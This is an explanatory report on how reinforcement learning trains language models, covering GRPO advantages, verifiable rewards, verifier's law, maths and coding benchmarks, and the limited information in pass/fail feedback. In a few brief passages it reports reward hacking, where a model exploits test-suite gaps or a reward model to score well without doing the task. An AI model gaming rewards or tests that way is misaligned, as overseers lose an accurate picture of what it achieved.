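# Which tasks reinforcement learning can train AI to do, given the quality and delay of feedback

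## What is reinforcement learning, and what does it need from a task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score for how well the action turned out, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the older research dealt with backgammon, video games and simulated control problems, and *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) notes that the simulator in such work can be reset freely. AI companies now apply reinforcement learning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a product head at Scale AI, a firm that helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models, as saying that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement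 learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. This is one supplier's estimate of its own business, so it is better evidence of the direction of the shift than of its size.

Reinforcement learning has so far produced its largest gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly. Managing a company, by contrast, produces few results, which arrive slowly and are hard to trace to a particular decision. Whether reinforcement learning can train a model for that kind of work depends on how the method works and what it needs from a task.

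### From predicting text to acting

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, the computer picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it uses to compute the probabilities.

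Developers usually train language models in stages, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives formulas for the objectives of the early stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to maximise the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over an enormous body of text, where xₜ is the token at position t in the text. This means the model learns to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Supervised fine-tuning then maximises the same kind of sum over a curated set of instructions and responses, but counts only the response tokens, so the model learns to answer a request rather than continue a document.

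In both of these stages the training text already exists, but in reinforcement learning the model produces the text and the developers supply only a way of scoring it.

Fixing a software bug is a task that has all these parts. *SWE-World* (2026) reduces such a task to four things: a repository (the project's folder of code), the version of the code to start from, a bug report, and a set of tests that a correct fix must pass. *MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, on 4,574 such tasks built from real bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub.

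The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that turns a situation into a choice of action or text. In bug fixing, the situation is the bug report plus everything the model has read since, and the choice is the next command to type. An *attempt*, or rollout, is one complete try at the task, from the bug report to the scored result. Luo and colleagues allowed up to 100 turns per attempt, each consisting of a command and the computer's output. Attempts take place in an *environment*, the software or physical setting that responds to the policy's actions. Kantrowitz describes an environment for a model learning to use banking websites, a mock-up of the steps a customer might take. For bug fixing, the environment is a container, a sealed-off copy of the repository. Each attempt gets its own container because two attempts editing the same files would make each other's scores unreliable.

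When the attempt ends, a *verifier* checks it and produces the *reward*, the number that training is meant to raise. Here the verifier is a hidden test suite, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *SWE-Master* (2026), another bug-fixing project, uses tests that failed before the fix and must now pass, and tests that passed before and must still pass, so a repair that breaks something else gets a reward of 0.

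A *verifiable reward* comes from a reliable automatic check, such as running a test suite or comparing an answer with a known one. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers of Mellum 2, a language model, chose RLVR because a program could check the answer to every training problem. They therefore didn't need to train a second model as a judge, whose errors, according to the report, could have dominated the signal. When a program can't check the answers, a person or another model has to judge them.

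A task's *horizon* is how long it runs, in steps, tokens or time, before its result is known. The bug-fixing attempts averaged about 13,000 tokens when training began and 33,000 sixty training steps later, as the policy took more turns to investigate before editing anything. Over the same period the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that succeed, rose from about 0.11 to about 0.43, with a peak near 0.6. Luo and colleagues measured this on the training collection, so the figures are good evidence that the procedure works but weaker evidence about other kinds of bugs.

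### One training step

Each of those sixty steps used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO became widely known when the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI used it for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Mellum 2 developers use a variant of it.

In each training step, the policy first attempts the same bug several times, eight in the work of Luo and colleagues. The attempts differ because the computer draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. One attempt may open the right file at once, while another may rewrite a correct function. The verifier then scores all eight. For example, if attempts 1 and 2 pass the tests and the other six fail, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

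Next, each attempt receives an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The two successes lie 0.75 above it and the six failures 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, √((2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8) = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. A success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

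The training procedure then updates the policy by shifting its parameters slightly, so that every token the policy wrote in attempts 1 and 2 becomes more probable in the situation where it occurred, and every token it wrote in the other six attempts becomes less probable. The advantage determines how strongly the update pushes each token's probability up or down, and it is the same for all tokens in an attempt. The update excludes the computer's replies to the policy's commands, since the policy did not write them. The next step repeats the procedure with other bugs and the updated policy.

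How hard the procedure pushes depends on how many of the eight attempts succeed:

| Successes in 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no update | none |

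A rare success gets a large weight in the update, and so does a rare failure. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from that bug. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for pass/fail rewards with both outcomes in the group, the whole update on a task equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between the average success and the average failure. With k successes in G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. The standard deviation therefore scales the whole update, even though each advantage is divided by it.

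Practitioners disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, which makes the strength of the update proportional to the square of the standard deviation. Other things equal, a bug that one attempt in eight fixes then gets 44% of the weight of a bug that half of them fix, compared with 66% under GRPO. In a small controlled run, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved results on the hardest problems, where Dr. GRPO stalled. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose scores are all the same. These choices shift effort between easy and hard tasks, but a group of eight identical scores provides no training signal under any variant.

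An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, then compares the actual reward with that prediction. Shao and colleagues compared it with the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. They kept clipping, which limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Researchers seem to have become less keen on the penalty. Shao and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.04, DeepSeek-AI 0.001, and Luo and colleagues zero.

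### How this differs from supervised learning

Shao and colleagues also show that supervised fine-tuning and GRPO fit one formula. For each token in a text, both methods take the direction of parameter change that makes the token more probable and multiply it by a coefficient. They then add up the results to get the update. In supervised fine-tuning, people select the text beforehand and every coefficient is 1. In GRPO, the current policy writes the text and the coefficient is essentially the advantage, which can be negative.

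To train a model to fix the bug, supervised learning needs a complete record of a good repair, command by command. A 20,000-token record provides 20,000 small corrections, each showing which token should have come next. Reinforcement learning needs only the tests, but they return a single pass or fail for the entire attempt. A fail does not show which command was wrong or what would have worked better.

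Reinforcement learning is attractive because the policy can find solutions that no demonstration contains. DeepSeek-AI suspected that human examples of reasoning would narrow the model's search, so it trained one version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained model. R1-Zero became strong at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the main R1 model, the company added a stage of training on supervised examples before reinforcement learning. So the two methods work better together, with demonstrations giving the policy a usable starting point and rewards improving it from there.

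Lambert, who helped coin the term RLVR, writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that supervised tuning usually goes over its examples once or twice, whereas RLVR can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. Not every run repeats its problems that often. DeepSeek-AI went through its questions only 1.6 times in training R1-Zero, but it sampled 16 attempts at each question every time, so even a short run involves a lot of repetition.

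### Five properties of a trainable task

For a GRPO step to work, some sampled attempts must succeed, the scores must be correct and arrive soon, the task must be repeatable, and the change in each token's probability must be related to what that token contributed.

1. The pass rate must be above zero, because training can only make more likely what the policy already does now and then. When training began, the policy of Luo and colleagues fixed about one bug in nine. At that rate a group of eight attempts at a typical bug contains no success about 39% of the time (0.89⁸); at one success in a hundred it would be 92%, and at none it is always. Verma's advice for a policy in that position is to start with supervised fine-tuning, and to give partial credit if the reward still sticks at zero.

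2. The verifier must be accurate, which means that attempts that did the job score higher than attempts that did not. A container that fails to start would give a zero to an attempt that had no chance to succeed, and the update would then push against blameless behaviour. The *SWE-Master* developers leave such attempts out of the training altogether.

3. The delay before the score must be short, since the policy keeps changing and a late score grades a version of it that no longer exists. A test suite can run as soon as the last edit is in place, and in the faster of two set-ups that Luo and colleagues timed, the attempts were never more than one training step out of date. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* points to scientific and robotics tasks as cases where feedback can take hours or days.

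4. Repetition must be cheap, so that many attempts can start from the same state, in parallel, without using anything up. A task with this property is *replayable*. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. A mathematics question is no worse for the wear, whereas a company cannot launch the same product 16 times from the same morning.

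5. It must be possible to trace the result to particular steps, a problem that researchers call *credit assignment*. When a policy writes a five-line function and a test fails, the fault lies somewhere in five lines. When a bug fix runs to 33,000 tokens, GRPO gives the decisive edit and a dozen pointless file searches the same advantage, and only the average over many attempts can separate them. Interconnects puts typical attempts at mathematics and code at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the tasks that people hope to train on next at 1 million to 100 million.

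Bug fixing does well on most of these properties and only moderately on the fifth, and improving one can worsen another. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, one training step on three processors took 572 seconds when sampling and updating ran side by side, and 1,164 seconds when they took turns. Much of that time was due to long attempts that had to wait for the computer's replies. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, calls running the tests the most faithful reward, but finds that testing whole repositories takes so much computation that some developers use less demanding substitutes. One project, SWE-RL, skips the tests and scores a fix by its similarity to a reference solution, which takes very little computation but marks down correct repairs that look different.

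## Why has it worked best in mathematics and programming?

Reinforcement learning succeeded at board games long before anyone applied it to language models on a large scale. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against itself. The following year DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of Go, chess and shogi. It learned all three games by playing against itself and surpassed the best earlier programs.

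Board games have almost everything reinforcement learning needs. The rules decide who won, so the reward is never wrong, and a computer can play thousands of games at once. Self-play also keeps the pass rate well above zero, because a program playing a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, however badly it plays.

But skill at Go is no use outside Go, so DeepMind had to train AlphaZero separately for each game. A language model is trained on text about nearly every kind of work, so it begins with some chance of success at many tasks. Of those tasks, mathematics and programming problems were the ones a computer could score almost as reliably as a game. Language models were still weak at mathematics in 2021, when one that OpenAI had trained on school arithmetic scored 55% on a test where children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at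 math*.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The first large gain came with o1, which OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out its reasoning in a long chain of thought before giving an answer. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. On problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th. Human raters strongly preferred an early version of o1 for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some writing tasks.

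OpenAI released few details of the training. Four months later, DeepSeek-AI published its full training method in *DeepSeek-R1*. R1-Zero, the version trained without human examples of reasoning, received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct result and one for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Its accuracy on the same AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

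DeepSeek-AI trained the main R1 model in four stages and tested it after each one. The third stage used about 800,000 examples, many of them the model's own best answers, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | Real bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 1444 | 43.2% | 24.7% |
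| 1. Supervised tuning on thousands of examples | 59.0% | 1534 | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 74.0% | 1687 | 44.6% | 55.8% |
| 3. Supervised tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1746 | 45.6% | 62.1% |
| 4. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks and preferences | 79.8% | 2029 | 49.2% | 87.6% |

Scores mostly rose on the kinds of tasks that each stage rewarded. The second stage rewarded correct answers and code that passed tests, and it added 15 points on AIME but only 6 on general requests. The last stage added a reward model, a separate model that predicts which of two answers a judge would prefer. Scores then rose 25 points on general requests and fewer than 2 on AIME. DeepSeek-AI used the reward model only for the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against it led to reward hacking, in which the model being trained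 earns high rewards without doing the intended task.

Bug fixing improved much less, although a test suite can check it. DeepSeek-AI attributes this to having done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because the tests took so long to run. This is the company's own account, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a reliable check is of limited use if it is slow.

### Verifier's law

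In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this pattern into a general rule. The rule is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, in direct proportion. Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution.
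2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Proposing a new diet takes one sentence, but testing it takes years. Preparation can make checking easier, since an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check and a good set of tests does the same for a programming exercise. Teachers, contest organisers and programmers had been writing answer keys and tests for decades before anyone used them to train a language model.

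The rule can't be tested as a strict law because Wei gives no unit for either verifiability or ease of training. His evidence is also weaker than it looks. He points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are hardly any hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with the solved ones.

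The rule is also partly circular. Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a reinforcement learning environment, which makes it true by definition that reinforcement learning applies to verifiable tasks. Training on such a task can still fail. If the task is to guess a random 40-character password, a computer can check guesses instantly, in bulk and without error, but every attempt scores zero, so the policy learns nothing. The password task fails the fifth condition, but so do most mathematics problems, because their answers are either right or wrong. Wei's remedy for those problems is to average the scores over many of them, which works only if the policy sometimes succeeds.

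The five conditions don't include the model's existing ability. In mathematics and programming, that ability came from text, since the web has many worked solutions and a lot of working code. Work in both fields is unusually easy to check and unusually well documented, so we can't tell from their success alone which advantage mattered more. Verifier's law describes a strong tendency among tasks that a model can already do occasionally.

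### What the automatic checks measure and miss

The simplest check in mathematics is answer matching. The policy puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the known answer. The program ignores the working, so a lucky guess or an attempt in which two errors cancel out earns the full reward. A guess is much more likely to be right when there are four options to choose from than when the answer is a three-digit number.

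Answer matching also requires someone to know the answer already. In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes such problems from those that come with a way to check solutions, such as a coding task supplied with tests. Proofs can't be graded by matching a final answer. OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

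A program's test suite covers only the cases someone thought to include. If the task is to sort a list of numbers, and no list in the tests contains the same number twice, a program that sorts the list but deletes duplicates would pass every test. Ordinary tests also don't measure whether another programmer could understand the code or change it safely. A model can learn to exploit these gaps during training.

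Lean closes most of these gaps for mathematics. It is a programming language in which people write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the reward is 1. Nobody needs to know the answer beforehand, so the check works even on unsolved problems. The kernel could contain a bug, so developers have written versions of it in several programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the same bug is unlikely to appear in two of them.

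Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Two Lean organisations ran several independent checkers on it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they certified the statement as well as the proof. Checking the statement was manageable because the Riemann hypothesis is short and famous.

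OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, was more contentious. The company announced that it had proved the theory's existence, which is part of another famous prize problem. Peter Woit, a critic at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If Woit is right, the proof is valid but the announcement described a different theorem. A proof checker could not have detected this mismatch, because it checks only the code.

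A reward from Lean also doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the proof. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, recalls that a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze without fully understanding the proof.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with models that wrote their solutions in ordinary language rather than Lean, according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025). The start-up Harmonic reached the same standard with a system that wrote its solutions in Lean.

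### Where results stood in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, built FrontierMath to test models on very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In July 2025, the best score on Tier 4, its most difficult part, was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to the group's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%. That score is for a revised version of Tier 4, so it is not exactly comparable with the earlier ones, but the revision could hardly account for such a large rise.

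OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath invite some suspicion because the company paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. If this had helped its models, they should do better on those 28. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the problems OpenAI could not see. With so few problems, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that access raised that model's score.

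Research mathematics followed on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another lowers the exponent that describes how the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size, from about 2.37 to 2.25. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model solved roughly one in eleven. Lean could in principle have checked a proof of any of them, so ease of verification does not explain why the model solved some and not others.

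About 42% of the main results came with Lean code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. People used to take years to write such proofs, which limited how much mathematics Lean could check, but AI now does much of this work too. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

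One example from programming is recovering the source code of video games. A finished game is machine code, the raw instructions for a processor, without the names and structure that made the source code readable. Hobbyists write new code, compile it (translate it into machine code) and compare the result with the original game byte by byte. The result of this comparison is hard to dispute, and it shows which parts already match, so it comes close to meeting all five of Wei's conditions. It does not measure how readable the new source is. Volunteer teams used to spend years on a single game, but by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do the work, as 404 Media reported that month in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*.

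A benchmark called SRE-Bench measures a related skill, working out a program's logic without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9%.

### How much came from reinforcement learning?

R1-Zero gives the clearest published measurement of what reinforcement learning adds, because DeepSeek-AI tested the model before and after, with no supervised stage in between. Its AIME score rose greatly, but the gain depended on what the model had already learned from text. The base model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including much mathematics and code. DeepSeek-AI believes this allowed it to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. Some of the web pages in the training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have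 indirectly learned some of their reasoning.

Part of the gain also came from longer reasoning. R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and when DeepSeek-AI doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and length jumped. Longer answers use more computation, but the model also had to learn to use the extra length well, and a before-and-after comparison of scores cannot separate these two effects.

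It is easier to measure the effect of extra attempts after training has finished, since the model stays the same. When R1-Zero answered each AIME problem 16 times and the most common answer counted, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. OpenAI published similar figures for o1:

| How o1 answered each AIME problem | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 74% |
| Most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% |
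| Best of 1,000 attempts, as ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

The effect was larger in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same conditions as the human contestants, with 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when a selection procedure chose the submissions, compared with about 156 if they had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. The differences between these scores did not come from additional training, but they did depend on a judge that could mark thousands of programs automatically, so an easily checked task helps a model both during training and afterwards.

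The mathematical results of 2026 took widely varying amounts of computation. In August OpenAI announced ten results, including the first construction of a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic object whose existence had been an open question. Finding all ten took about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The October results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

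The Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took a much bigger effort. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its attempt at the prize problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Such a large team may have been necessary for the hardest problem, but it does not explain the hundreds of other results.

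Some of the apparent progress may also come from asking models questions that nobody had asked them before. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that such a result shows that a model is better only if earlier models fail on the same problem. A mathematician soon got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the disproof. In ordinary chats, two earlier models likewise reproduced a newer model's construction of non-sofic groups, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. These repeats are not quite a fair test, because the person posing the problem again already knows that a solution is within reach. Still, they suggest that existing models could do more mathematics than anyone had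 asked of them.

The laboratories have not published enough to show how much of the newest models' success is due to reinforcement learning. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives no figures for each. For the October manuscripts, it withheld the model's name, the prompts and the amount of computation used on each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has also asked for a list of the problems the model failed to solve.

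It is also unclear from OpenAI's announcement whether the model was rewarded during training for proofs that Lean accepted. In August, the model found its arguments first and then translated them into Lean, so Lean was checking finished work.

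## How much can a model learn from one attempt?

A bug-fixing attempt may run to 33,000 tokens, but the policy gets back only one result at the end, pass or fail. That result carries at most one bit of information. Critics have argued that this is too little for reinforcement learning to achieve much. They calculate this limit correctly, but only some of their conclusions follow from it.

### The information in a pass or a fail

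Information theory measures a result by how surprising it is. A result with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so something that happens half the time carries 1 bit, and something that happens once in a thousand times carries about 10. If a policy passes a task with probability p, a pass carries −log₂ p bits and a fail carries −log₂(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information in one attempt:

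H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when the pass rate is 50%, which is the maximum. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a pass carries about 10 bits but happens only about once in a thousand attempts. A fail carries almost no information because it was nearly certain, so the average is about 0.011 bits per attempt. The average is the same for a task that the policy passes 99.9% of the time.

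| Pass rate | Average information per attempt | Chance that 8 attempts all fail | Chance that 64 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.4% | almost zero |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 99% | 94% |

In supervised learning, by contrast, if the right answer is one word and the model gave that word a probability of 0.1%, each demonstration provides 10 bits of information. Demonstrations therefore provide the most information where the model is weakest, while pass/fail results provide the most where it succeeds about half the time.

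The information a model can get from a given amount of computation is the number of attempts it can make multiplied by the bits in each attempt. Long attempts reduce the number of attempts, and pass rates near 0% or 100% reduce the bits in each. Low pass rates also matter more than they appear to in the table. In pretraining, each tenfold improvement tends to take about the same amount of computation. If that holds in reinforcement learning, raising the pass rate from 0.001% to 0.01% takes about as much computation as raising it from 1% to 10%, and a model that started from nothing would do most of its training at pass rates so low that results carry almost no information.

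In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much less information a model gets per token from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. A token of pretraining text can teach the model at most about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Once the model can predict text fairly well, each token adds only about 3 bits. Ord assumes that reasoning attempts around the time of o1 ran to more than 10,000 tokens and each returned at most 1 bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses that software tasks that take a person an hour or two use a million tokens per attempt, which makes the information per token another hundred times lower.

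Ord describes these figures as upper limits. A model may not absorb all the available information, and much of the information in pretraining data is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

### Why training works anyway

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, even though by this count it provided very little information. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, and at one bit each their results would fit in less than a megabyte. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at 3 bits each comes to about 5.5 terabytes, or about eight million times as much.

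The number of bits doesn't measure how relevant they are to a task. Most of the information in pretraining text is about names, phrasing and facts that are irrelevant to a competition problem, while a pass or fail on that problem is entirely about it. A model that already knows a thousand ways to approach a problem needs only about 10 bits to identify the best one. A small amount of information can therefore change a score a lot if the model can almost do the task already.

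Rejection fine-tuning offers a way to test this explanation. It discards the failed attempts and trains on every token of the successful ones, as if each were a demonstration. It has the same attempts to work with as GRPO and gets a correction for every token, so it should do better than GRPO if the number of bits is decisive. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compared the two on a small model trained from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and overtook it.

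The reason was that successful attempts often contained faulty steps, which rejection fine-tuning copied along with the good ones. GRPO also compared the successes with failed attempts at the same problem. Faulty steps were more common in the failures, so GRPO made those steps less likely. This is one artificial task, but the researchers could check every step the model wrote, which is impossible with ordinary reasoning.

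So the bit count is a poor guide to how far a score can rise. It does explain why nobody teaches a model English this way, since a language takes far more information than a few million passes and fails can hold. The objection about length also still holds. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative quotes Steve Newman's example of a model that would learn one bit a month while training to manage month-long projects. The objection about low pass rates is stronger in practice than H(p) implies.

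### When every attempt fails

A failed attempt at a task with a 1% pass rate carries about 0.014 bits of information. GRPO discards even that when every attempt in a group fails. For a group of K attempts at a task with pass rate p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ᴷ (*I-SDPO*, 2026). At a pass rate of 1%, increasing the group from eight attempts to 64 lowers that chance only from 92% to 53%.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a problem without a single successful attempt contributes nothing to training under GRPO, two older methods, or MaxRL, the method it proposes. MaxRL gives more weight to hard problems that the policy has solved at least once, and it kept more of the training problems useful than GRPO did.

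Eight failures also don't prove that the model can't solve a problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that problems with no successes in eight attempts include both unsolvable ones and ones the model rarely solves. A model with a 1% pass rate on a problem usually fails all eight attempts, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. A developer who discards every problem the model fails eight times will throw out many that it could have learned from.

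*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) measured the share of problems on which every attempt failed at many points during training, and found that it was strongly negatively correlated with the model's performance (−0.86). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model fails more problems whatever made it worse.

### Raising the pass rate

The most effective remedy is a better starting model. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train the model further on text that resembles the target task, so that some attempts succeed from the start. The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often simplifying steps appeared one after another in their pretraining data. Models that had seen long runs of these steps later learned to combine them, while a model that had seen nearly the same proportion of them, but scattered, did much worse.

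Another remedy is to choose tasks by difficulty. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at pass rates between 20% and 80%, at least 83.2% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure. As the policy improves, developers have to replace tasks that have become easy with harder ones. Self-play raised the difficulty automatically for AlphaZero.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested two simple forms of selection on mathematics problems. One ignored any group whose scores were all the same, and the other permanently dropped a problem once the policy solved it at least 90% of the time. Both raised the level at which performance plateaued.

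Dropping easy problems doesn't help with problems the model fails on every attempt. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls these the dead zone and gives the model the opening part of a correct solution to continue from. The model finishes correctly more often when it receives more of the solution, so a controller can choose the length that produces the desired pass rate. On the paper's hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts, and the partial solutions made many of the rest usable for training. The method only works for problems that already have a worked solution.

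Partial credit lets a model learn even when every attempt fails. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) rewards a program by the share of tests it passes. If eight attempts all fail, but one passes three tests out of ten and the others pass none, their scores differ and the model can learn from the difference. A score out of ten has eleven possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine scale. Partial credit also rewards programs that pass the easy tests by a method that could never pass the hard ones. Scoring the steps within an attempt is a separate technique with its own problems.

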